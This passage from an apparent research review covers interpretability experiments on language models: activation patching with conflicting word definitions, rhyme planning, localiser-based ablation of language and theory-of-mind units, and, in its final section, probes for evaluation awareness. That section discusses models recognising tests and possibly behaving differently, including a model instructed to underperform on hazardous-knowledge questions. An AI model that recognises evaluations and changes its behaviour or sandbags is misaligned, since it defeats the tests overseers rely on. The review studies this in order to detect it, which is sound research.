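The researchers then patched activations from neutral prompts into conflict prompts in the five smallest models. They used only opposites, as in "In this game, small means big. Question: In this game, a synonym of small is". They patched up to three tokens: the first "small", the word "big" in the definition, and the second "small". The neutral prompt has another word in place of "small" but the same "big". The table gives the normalised recovery of the preference for "big" over "tiny":

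| Model | First "small" | Second "small" | Both | Both and "big" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.46 | −2.35 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | −3.33 | −1.20 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| OLMo-1B | −0.02 | −0.58 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

The negative values make sense if patching a word works like replacing it. Patching only the first "small" is then like defining "item" but asking about "small", so the definition no longer helps. Patching both makes the definition and the question match again.

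Patching all three tokens gave a recovery of 0.92 to 1.06, which was 0.11 to 0.36 more than patching the best pair. The researchers made this comparison at the layer where the three-token patch worked best, which favours that patch. To check that the advantage didn't just come from fitting the layer and tokens to the chosen items, they repeatedly picked both on some items and measured recovery on others. The average advantage was still 0.11 to 0.39, though in the two instruction-tuned models it varied enough between splits that the 95% interval included zero.

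The advantage also depends on depth. When the researchers used the best layer for each combination, patching the two occurrences of "small" near the input was enough for a strong recovery. They point out that only these tokens differ between the prompts, so patching them early is almost the same as replacing the words.

The same reasoning applies to the three-token patch. In three of the five models, its best layer was 2 or 3. By then, "big" may already carry information from the "small" before it, so replacing the input completely means patching "big" as well. The other two models are more informative, because their best layers were 12 and 15, about halfway up. In Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, patching both occurrences of "small" still left almost a third of the gap, and patching "big" as well closed it. This suggests that part of the conflict had spread to "big", which was unchanged between the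 prompts. It doesn't show how the model resolves the conflict, because the patch removes the familiar word that caused it.

### An activation from another item

To test whether any activation from a neutral prompt would have worked as well at "big", the researchers took the activation there from the same position in another item, while keeping the matching activations at both occurrences of "small". Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and average recovery was negative in every model, ranging from −0.54 to −4.26.

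The scores of the two answers show why. In Gemma-2-2B, the patches changed the average logits as follows:

| Source of the activation at "big" | Right answer | Familiar rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Another item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

Both patches suppress the familiar rival. The patch from another item suppresses it more, but also removes the support for the right answer. Measuring only the rival's score would have made the wrong patch look better.

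The control rules out the idea that the patch works merely by disturbing the familiar meaning. It gives less evidence about what the activation at "big" contains. Other items generally have different answers, so patching in an activation from "hot means cold" puts "cold" where the definition should give "big". The model would then fail even if the activation contained only the word's identity. The experimenters acknowledge that they would need donors with the same answer, such as "tiny means big", to test whether the activation also records that "big" is the meaning of the defined word.

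The table of recoveries already contains a better-matched comparison. Leaving "big" unpatched keeps the right word, but in the version from the conflict prompt, and lowers the recovery by only 0.11 to 0.36. Most of the damage from the foreign activation therefore comes from losing the word "big", and much less from the difference between its two versions.

The choice of items limits the results further. The researchers included only items on which a model had shown interference from the familiar meaning, because the others had no gap to close. This left at most 32 items per model, and 14 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The patches therefore don't cover cases in which a small model successfully ignored the familiar meaning. They also cover only opposites, where the strength of the familiar association didn't predict the interference.

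### Rhyming with the line before

With rhymes, the word that differs between the prompts comes well before the word researchers want to explain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features come from an auxiliary network trained to break activations down into recognisable concepts. Suppressing both features and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but only when done at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for a different word at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

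Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for such a site in 14 open models with a method that needs no auxiliary network. They used five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word: doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain and fright/fear. In one pair, "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear" are both followed by the start of the second line, "and hoped that". The last words in each pair are close in meaning, so the topic stays similar while the rhyme changes. After a successful patch from the second prompt into the first, a model continued with "someone would appear".

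Ma and Rui patched either the rhyme word (the last word of the first line) or the line break, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word. With all layers patched at once, they got these percentages from 100 samples per cell:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Rhyme word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4 | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8 | 53 | 2 |
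| Qwen3 14 | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32 | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4 | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12 | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27 | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1 | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3 | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8 | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70 | 75 | 2 |

Patching the rhyme word is again almost pure input replacement, because it is the only word that differs and patching it at every layer is practically the same as giving the model the other prompt. The figures in this column mainly measure how often each model rhymes, which is why they rise with model size in Qwen3. They are useful as a ceiling for the figures at the line break, where the token is the same in both prompts.

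Only Gemma-3-27B shows a clear effect at the line break. Llama-3 doesn't show one even at 70 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the difference. When Ma and Rui patched single layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching at the rhyme word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching at the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Patching at the comma between the two had almost no effect. The 63% figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs, which ranged from 40 to 90%, but steering with differences of means, which used many more prompts, gave the same pattern.

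Garg and Beck's results suggest that influence should move from changed to unchanged tokens in any model. Gemma-3-27B is unusual in that influence moves to the line break. In the other models, later tokens seem to get the rhyme directly from the word.

Measuring what the line break encodes would not have revealed this difference. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the last word of a model's second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word after it. Yet in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect. The line break may contain information about the rhyme simply because it attends to the word before it.

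### A plan or another look at the rhyme word

An effect at the line break is compatible with two explanations. The model may have selected an ending there and then written the line to lead to it, or the line break may hold a copy of the first line's rhyme, which the model uses later when it produces the rhyming word.

The results of Ma and Rui's search for the components involved fit copying from the rhyme word at least as well as planning an ending. They ranked attention heads by how strongly the line break attends to the rhyme word. The top three have attention weights of 0.95 to 0.99, but patching only these had almost no effect. Patching the top five along the path from the rhyme word to the line break redirected 57% of the rhymes, close to the 63% from replacing the whole state at the best layer. Patching MLPs at the line break redirected none. So the heads bring in information from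 the rhyme word, but there is no sign that MLPs at the line break use it to choose an ending. That information could still include candidate endings if the model had already worked them out at the rhyme word.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a stricter test for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must also shape the words before it so that they lead up to it (backward planning). A simple case is "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3 14B continues with "an". Here a later word does seem to influence an earlier one. Suppressing features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and this effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, which suggests that the "accountant" features acted mostly through other features rather than favouring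 "an" directly.

Hanna and Ameisen found little of this in couplets. Near the end of the second line, the larger Qwen-3 models attend back to the end of the first and retrieve the rhyme's sound. Steering the features for that sound changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in these models, so the first condition holds. To test the second, they removed the last word from the steered lines and from the original ones, then had the model complete both while steering towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered wording hadn't made that rhyme more likely.

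Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a different test in 23 models. They took second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and let the model fill in the ending. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Steering also changed the wording. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B wrote "enduring every trick", but with steering towards words like "rain" it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

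This is evidence that the wording leads up to the rhyme, but topic may be a confound. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably more often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject could suggest "light" without any plan to rhyme. Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often other rhymes appeared, which doesn't remove this effect. Their steering vectors are differences of means, so they may include topic too. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison is less open to this objection because they kept the steering the same and tested whether the new wording helps produce the new rhyme. But it could miss a small effect if the steering is strong enough to produce the rhyme after almost any wording.

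An intervention at the line break can also affect the rhyme by changing the next word. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) added features for new rhyme words at the line break in small open models. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word, "around", became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, typically in lines like "Around the beach he soon found out." The intervention raised the number of lines with the intended rhyme from 21 to 38. But when Jacopin excluded lines in which the added word appeared before the end, the intervention lowered the number from 20 to 4.

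Jacopin then replaced the entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the preceding rhyme word. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference within chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The states at the line break differed between the poems, so in Gemma 2 2B they encode the rhyme word but don't determine the rhyme. This agrees with what Ma and Rui found in every model except Gemma-3-27B. Their result for that model can't come from a changed first word, because their prompts already supply the opening of the second line.

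Maar and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma3 27B to test directly whether the model still relies on access to the rhyme word. The model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the rhyme word or the line break alone, but mostly failed when they blocked both. The line break is therefore one of two routes to the rhyme, and the model can rhyme without it. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model reads the rhyme from the line break in normal use or only after a patch has put a conflicting rhyme there. The blocking experiment suggests that the model makes some use of the line break normally, since its wording led up to the rhyme most reliably when both routes were open.

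Gemma3 27B is still the most likely of these open models to be planning its rhymes. Steering it at the line break changed both the rhyme and the wording before it, nearly as much as steering at the rhyme word did. Researchers could test this more strictly by combining the two methods. They would patch activations at the line break between prompts whose first lines end in "fright" and "fear", remove the first line and the final word, and check whether the remaining words still lead to a rhyme with "fear". Because the two first lines have nearly the same meaning, topic could explain much less of the result.

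## Theory-of-mind and language units

After using a functional localiser on a language model, researchers can do an experiment that is impossible in healthy people, which is to delete the units that responded more to one set of stimuli and see which abilities the model loses.

### Sentences and made-up words

Researchers find the areas of a person's brain that process language by having the person read sentences and lists of made-up words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence", and selecting the areas that respond more to the sentences. People with damage confined to these areas lose much of their language but can largely still do arithmetic and work out what others think.

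AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same material: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 made-up words. Their "units" are the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. For each unit, they compared the size of its activation at the last token between the two sets, using a t-statistic:

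t = (critical mean − control mean) / √(s²_critical / n_critical + s²_control / n_control)

Here s² is the variance within a set and n is the number of stimuli in that set. They set the units with the highest t to zero and compared the resulting damage with the damage from zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen units.

Ten intact models averaged 73.3% across three language benchmarks. Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered the average to 61.0%, and removing the top 1% lowered it to 44.8%. Removing the same numbers of random units left it at 73.0% and 70.9%. With its top 1% of units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

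The selected units matter, but the contrast that selects them is coarse. Sentences have familiar words, grammar, meaning and partly predictable continuations, and lists of made-up words have none of these. (Predictability may be part of what the contrast is meant to capture, since *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) points out that the human language network also responds to which words tend to occur together.) The researchers also cut every stimulus to 12 tokens. Made-up words split into more tokens than real ones, so the models probably received most of each sentence but only the first few items of each list.

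AlKhamissi and colleagues separated some of these factors with two mixed conditions: scrambled real words, which have no grammar, and sentences with made-up content words, which have grammar but few real words. The selected units' responses resembled the brain's, which are strongest for normal sentences and weakest for scrambled made-up words. The units also responded less to equations and computer code. These results are good evidence that the units are selective for ordinary text. They don't show that the model's other abilities are located elsewhere, because a model without these units can't understand any task given in words, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge.

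### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Prompts can be matched more closely within language. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones, using 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used half the pairs to select the top 1% of units and the other half to test the model. Removing these units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points across seven models, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model.

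Units selected from one half of the pairs overlapped by 63 to 95% with those from the other half, depending on the phenomenon. When the researchers randomly labelled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1%. The selection is therefore reliable. However, removing the units didn't reduce performance more on phenomena whose units were more consistent.

Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, shared 15 to 23% of their units, but only 6 to 8% with other grammatical phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models. To check whether the units merely respond to anything odd, they replaced nouns or verbs with others that fit the grammar but changed the meaning. Units selected this way shared 13% with the agreement units. This overlap is smaller than the overlap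 between kinds of agreement but larger than the overlap between agreement and other grammar, so some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words in general. They tested each set of units only on its own phenomenon, so we don't know whether removing the units for one kind of agreement would spare unrelated grammar.

### Selective units and important units

A unit is selective if it responds more to one set of stimuli than to another, and causally important if the model's behaviour depends on it. The t-statistic measures how reliable a difference is, not its size or its effect. Suppose a unit averages 1.01 on 100 critical stimuli and 1.00 on 100 control stimuli, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so its t is about 14. Another unit averages 5 and 3 on the same stimuli, with a standard deviation of 10, so its t is only 1.4. A localiser would pick the first unit even if nothing later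 in the network used the difference of 0.01.

But setting that unit to zero removes its entire activation of 1.01, 99% of which is also present on the control stimuli. Researchers thus select units by the difference between two conditions, then delete both that difference and what the conditions share. If the model fails, losing the shared part may be the reason.

Removing random units controls only for how many are removed, not for the size of their activations or which layers they are in, and it isn't always harmless. In Gemma-2B, removing 0.5% of units at random lowered scores on the language benchmarks by less than one point, but removing 1% lowered them by more than nine. Perhaps one of the three random draws included units essential to the model.

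Researchers can instead remove units that respond about equally to both sets of prompts (a t-statistic near zero). This tests whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much damage its removal does, but these units may also differ from the selected ones in size and depth. To find out whether the selected units matter for one ability in particular, researchers have to compare them with units selected for another ability.

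### False beliefs and outdated photographs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. The standard localiser for it contrasts 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated pictures or records. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a game at 3–3, expecting rain to postpone it, but the game ends 5–3. The question is what the family believes the score is. In one control story, novels from the early 1900s describe a rich country that has since fallen into depression, and the question is what the novels portray. Both stories involve out-of-date information, but only the first involves someone who believes it.

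Another localiser targets the multiple-demand network, a set of brain areas that become more active when almost any task gets harder. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted it for language models using 100 addition and subtraction problems with numbers from 100 to 200, and another 100 with numbers from 1 to 20.

Neither localiser worked consistently across the study's ten models. On average across the per-model results, accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 62% to 51% when the top 1% of theory-of-mind units were removed, and to 54% when random units were removed. The study reported selective damage in four models for theory of mind and in three for mathematics. In Phi-3.5-mini, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 51% to 18% but raised it on true-belief questions from 86% to 98%. This would happen if the model more often named an object's current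 location regardless of what the character knew. Removing random units had almost the same effect in this model.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, then tested both localisers more thoroughly, on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t, the 1% with the lowest t, or a random 1%, with 15 random draws. They tested theory of mind on three sets of false-belief questions and mathematics on three benchmarks, two of which include images. The models answered by generating the letter of an option.

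Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any benchmark. On MATH, a benchmark of 4,914 questions in algebra, geometry and other fields, removing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units from the arithmetic contrast lowered accuracy more than removing those from the false-belief contrast.

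The damage from the bottom units is not very surprising. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated, but the lowest values of t are strongly negative, so these units respond more to the control stimuli. A unit that responds more to easy sums may well matter for mathematics. Their formula also compares activations with their signs, so a unit that goes from −1 on easy sums to −5 on hard ones ends up near the bottom, although its activation on the hard sums is larger in magnitude. The failure of the top units is harder to explain. It shows at least that a high t in these contrasts is a poor guide to which units matter for the corresponding task.

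### What else the contrasts include

Unlike many of the photograph stories, the false-belief stories contain characters. The two sets also differ in topic and vocabulary, including verbs such as "believe" and "expect". With only 10 stories in each set, these differences don't average out well. Even if the two sets didn't differ, about 2.5% of units would by chance respond significantly more to the false-belief stories at the usual 5% level, which is more than the 1% the localiser keeps.

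The hard sums in the arithmetic contrast have longer numbers and mostly larger answers, so the contrast would select units that respond to three-digit numbers. Its rationale also applies poorly to transformers. Brain activity rises when a person works harder on a hard sum, but a transformer performs the same number of operations for every token, so there is no reason to expect the units that calculate to be more active when the numbers are larger.

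Both studies averaged activations over all tokens of a stimulus. In a story of several sentences, most of that average comes from reading the story, and little comes from the point where the model has to work out what someone believes. The arithmetic prompts in *The LLM Language Network* included the answer ("Solve 151 + 192? Answer: 343"), so the model could read them without calculating anything. These contrasts therefore mostly measure input processing.

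### Single and double dissociation

Suppose removing some units lowers accuracy on false-belief questions but not on sums. This single dissociation doesn't show that the units specialise in beliefs, because both tasks might depend on the same general capacity. If the removal leaves 60% of that capacity, and belief questions require 80% while sums require 50%, accuracy falls only on the belief questions.

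A double dissociation adds a second set of units whose removal has the opposite effect, lowering accuracy on sums but not on belief questions. Difficulty alone can't explain both results, because the harder task should suffer first each time. But both tasks could still use the same units if removing one set does more damage than removing the other. Accuracy on belief questions might drop with slight damage and then level off, while accuracy on sums holds up for longer and then collapses. Mild damage would then hurt accuracy on belief questions more, and severe damage would hurt accuracy on sums more. Removing equal numbers of units doesn't rule this out, because the amount of damage can still differ.

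Jamaa and colleagues compare theory-of-mind units with arithmetic units on the same questions, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference. But disabling the arithmetic units may do more damage in general, for example because 200 sums identify consistently active units better than 20 stories do. Testing the theory-of-mind units on mathematics as well would show whether this is so.

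### More stories and several contrasts

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed several of these weaknesses in a study of 20 models. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stimuli for each condition of four localisers, 1,400 in all, and recorded activations at the last token before the answer. One localiser matches the conditions very closely. In one example, both conditions use the same story, word for word, in which Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The critical question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money Ben now has.

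For two other localisers, they also required units to pass several contrasts, as in conjunction analysis. One compares stories about beliefs and desires with stories about outdated pictures and with descriptions of people, which controls for the mere presence of people. A unit's score is its lowest t-value across these comparisons. Compared with pooling all the stories, the stricter rule made no credible difference to the damage. One reason may be that they ranked units by the absolute value of the score, by their description. A unit with t-values of 3, 4 and −9 would rank highly because of the −9, although it fails one of the comparisons.

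As controls, they removed units with a t near zero, which avoids the problem with Jamaa and colleagues' bottom units. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, 0.06 more than removing the control units did (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11). Selectivity therefore predicted damage, but removing the control units did about three quarters as much. The results were similar for pragmatic tasks, which require working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

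Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share units, but they didn't establish that these units are specific to social reasoning. Removing the units did not harm performance on pragmatic tasks credibly more than on general language tests, and performance on keeping track of objects fell about as much as on the social tasks. Only two of the four localisers found units whose removal did more damage than the controls. One was the closely matched localiser with the games, and removing its units also harmed general language performance.

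### Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer

The clearest separation so far comes from a study that replaced the t-statistic altogether. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of minimal pairs with different right answers. For example, Ali has either just won or just lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. They scored each MLP neuron at the last token with attribution patching:

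attribution = (critical activation − control activation) × gradient

The gradient estimates how much changing the neuron's activation would change the logit difference between the two answers. A neuron that distinguishes the prompts perfectly still scores zero if the answer doesn't depend on it.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons and tested the model on every other task after replacing these neurons' activations with those from that task's control prompts. Averaged over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

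| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages are 25.9 and 2.5 points. Formal reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain task pairs, so it has the most weight in the 25.9-point average. Weighting the domains equally lowers that average to 19.1. The difference for social reasoning is not significant by itself (p = 0.07).

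Language and the other domains show a double dissociation here, since patching neurons from the other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. But patching misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, so it could show a dissociation where none exists. If both prompts of a physics problem have the same grammar, swapping the language neurons' activations changes almost nothing, even if the task needs those neurons. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, by also setting the neurons to zero. Zeroing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points elsewhere. The dissociation remains, but the effects are much smaller than with patching. For social reasoning, the corresponding drops were 1.5 and 0.6 points.

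Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar wording, prompt formats and answers. For instance, seven of the nine physical tasks share a format with two worked examples. Han and colleagues found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons even after they accounted for how similar the prompts' words and sentences were. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can handle the vocabulary but fails the reasoning tasks, and found little separation between the three kinds of reasoning. This is good evidence that topic alone doesn't explain the results.

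This evidence doesn't rule out response processes. GPT-2 fails mainly because it gives the same answer to both prompts of a pair, so it doesn't prepare different answers either. In the larger models, some shared neurons might prepare a number or the name of an emotion. Answer types can't be the whole explanation, because the formal tasks include sums in digits, sums in words, logic and code, which have quite different answers.

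### Why the results differ

| Study | Contrast | Selection | Replacement | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, theory of mind | 10 and 10 stories | highest t, average over tokens | zero | probability of each option |
| Jamaa and colleagues, theory of mind | 10 and 10 stories | highest t, average over tokens | zero | generated letter |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | 100 stimuli per condition | highest absolute t, last token | zero | probability of each option |
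| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 1,000 pairs per phenomenon | highest t, last token | zero | probability of each sentence |
| Han and colleagues | 204 to 2,664 pairs per task | estimated effect on the answer, last token | control activation | probability of each answer |

The choice of models can't explain much of the conflict, since Jamaa and colleagues tested four of the six models in which Han and colleagues found separate domains. The scoring method is a more plausible explanation, because a model with units removed may still prefer the right answer but be unable to produce its letter. But the null result doesn't depend on scoring the letter a model produces. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored probabilities, and four of their models also appear in Jamaa and colleagues' study. In three of these four, removing the theory-of-mind units did no more damage to accuracy on false-belief questions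 than removing random units. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell from 82% to 77% without the theory-of-mind units, and to 47% without random units.

The selection rule probably matters most. Attribution patching selects neurons that affect the answer, which is also what the ablation tests, while a t-test selects units with any reliable difference in activation between the paired prompts. The kind of unit may also matter. A number in the residual stream contains contributions from all earlier layers, so zeroing it can disrupt many processes at once, whereas an MLP neuron makes a single contribution. The replacement value explains part of the size of the effects, as the smaller effects of zeroing in Qwen2.5-32B show. The studies changed all three factors together, so none of them can show how much each contributes. Researchers could isolate the effect of the selection rule by using both rules to select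 MLP neurons on the same minimal pairs, then setting each set to zero.

The studies' findings on theory of mind differ less than their titles suggest. The effects are inconsistent in the first study, absent in the second, small in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study and not significant in Han and colleagues'. Han and colleagues' study also provides little evidence about false beliefs, because only one of its nine social tasks asks what someone believes. In that task, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model has to say whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. A model can answer by matching "inside" with "in the bakery", without representing a belief that differs from the facts.

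## Test format and awareness of being evaluated

Developers test language models before release, but the results can mislead if a model recognises the tests and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Some models write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test, but a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Several groups have therefore looked for evaluation awareness in models' activations by comparing test prompts with ordinary user requests. These prompts also differ in format, because many test prompts are multiple-choice questions in a fixed layout, which users rarely write.

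### Probes and interventions

A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score:

score = w · h + b

The direction w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. If the score is above a threshold, the probe labels the prompt "evaluation". Researchers can train w and b on labelled prompts, or use a difference of means as w. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

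A probe only reads activations, so a high AUROC doesn't show what the probe has detected or whether the model uses it. An intervention, such as adding a multiple of w to the residual stream, can show that w influences the output, but not what w represents.

Nguyen, Hoang et al. (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied both methods to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their best probe from about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each followed once by the letter for "yes" and once by the letter for "no". The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations at the two letters. On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them tests and half ordinary requests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters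 and 0.517 for random directions. It also worked on other datasets, and it labelled between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four deception datasets as tests.

Both versions of each question have the same format, so the contrast between them can't have introduced format into the probe direction. Even so, the probe classified some users' maths questions as tests because they resembled benchmark items. Nguyen and colleagues also told the model to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe direction restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a note about deployment to the end of the prompt restored 83%. Because the model had been told to do badly, its performance may not have depended on whether it recognised a test.

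### Separating format from context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two factors in a two-by-two design like the one for naming and recognising objects:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning dataset | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chats |

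The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so a probe could have distinguished them by length. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew a matching number of user requests from each range, 1,076 in total. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test.

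Devbunova then trained two probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, the usual contrast. The paired probe learned from all four kinds of prompt. In layer 24, they labelled these shares of the prompts "evaluation":

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
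| Dialogue lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels depend on the format of the request. It wrongly labels nearly all the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation", and the figures are almost the same in the other layers. Tone makes no difference, since the probe labelled practically none of the requests "evaluation" when DeepSeek-V3 made them more academic but left them free-form. Some multiple-choice rewrites had accidentally included an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation", so including the answers had partly hidden the effect of format.

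### What the paired probe learned

Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label, but the evidence for this is weaker because each cell of the design has its own source. The paired probe could succeed by learning to group prompts from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual separately from those from ShareGPT and DeepSeek-V3. Its accuracy doesn't rule this out, because its training and test prompts came from the same sources. Length could also help the probe, because Devbunova matched it only for the two kinds of prompt in the standard contrast, and the dialogue lines are shorter than the rest.

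The dialogue lines are also odd examples of evaluation, because the opening line of a conversation doesn't test anything without the question that originally followed it. Devbunova describes this cell as an approximation. Yet the paired probe labelled all of these lines "evaluation" and none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Real users could send either small talk or harmful requests, so that possibility doesn't explain the difference. The pattern is easier to explain if the probe detects MuTual text than if it detects tests.

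One control would train a probe on a meaningless grouping of the same prompts that puts benchmark questions with user requests, and dialogue lines with rewritten requests. If the prompts differed only in format and context, and the effects of the two added together, both groups would have the same average score on any linear probe. A probe that learned this grouping easily would be using something else, such as the prompts' source. A second control would test the paired probe on benchmarks and user requests from new sources.

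### Format as a clue

A user request with four answer options looks like a test. The label "ordinary use" describes where the request came from, which isn't part of the model's input. A model that infers its situation from the prompt might reasonably classify the request as a test.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models directly whether prompts from Devbunova's design were tests. Several models that had done fairly well on chat transcripts did no better than chance on these prompts. The AUROC of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. The model recognised more than 90% of the benchmark questions as tests but got almost none of the rewritten requests right. It thus made the same mistake as the standard probe.

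Larger models may use clues other than format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details such as invented names. At around 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned the purpose of the prompt or recall of a benchmark. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the stated reasons may not match how the models reached their answers.

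If a model recognises tests by their format, a probe that detects format may predict the model's judgement quite well. Format is a confound only for the stronger claim that the probe detects recognition itself, whatever clue prompted it. That claim matters most for safety tests designed to look like ordinary use, because a format probe would find nothing in them even if the model had recognised the test.

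### One task in 36 pairs of framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task text identical and changed only the message around it. Six messages announced an evaluation and six described ordinary use, which gives 36 pairs. Each pair produced a difference-of-means direction, which Noël then tested on the same 400 SAD prompts as earlier studies. The score was

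score = largest |AUROC − 0.5| in any layer

so 0 means no separation and 0.5 means perfect separation. The absolute value is there because such a direction can separate the prompts in either orientation.

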